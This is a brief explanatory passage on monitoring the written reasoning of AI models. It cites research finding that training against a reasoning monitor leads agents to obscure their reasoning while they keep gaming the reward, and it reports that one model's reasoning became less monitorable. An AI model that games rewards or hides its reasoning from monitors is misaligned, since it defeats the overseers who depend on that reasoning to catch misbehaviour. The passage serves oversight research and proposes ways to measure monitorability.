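*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) found that penalising an agent for what a monitor detects in its written reasoning can obscure that reasoning without stopping the gaming. One precaution is to let monitors read the reasoning but not use it to calculate the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the reasoning during training. It also stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a monitor reading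 it is less able to detect misbehaviour.

Training an agent against a monitor that reads only its final output may also obscure its written reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, as evidence. Developers who rely on written reasoning therefore need to keep measuring how much gaming it reveals. For example, they can test each new model on tasks with planted loopholes and count how many exploits a monitor catches by reading the reasoning.
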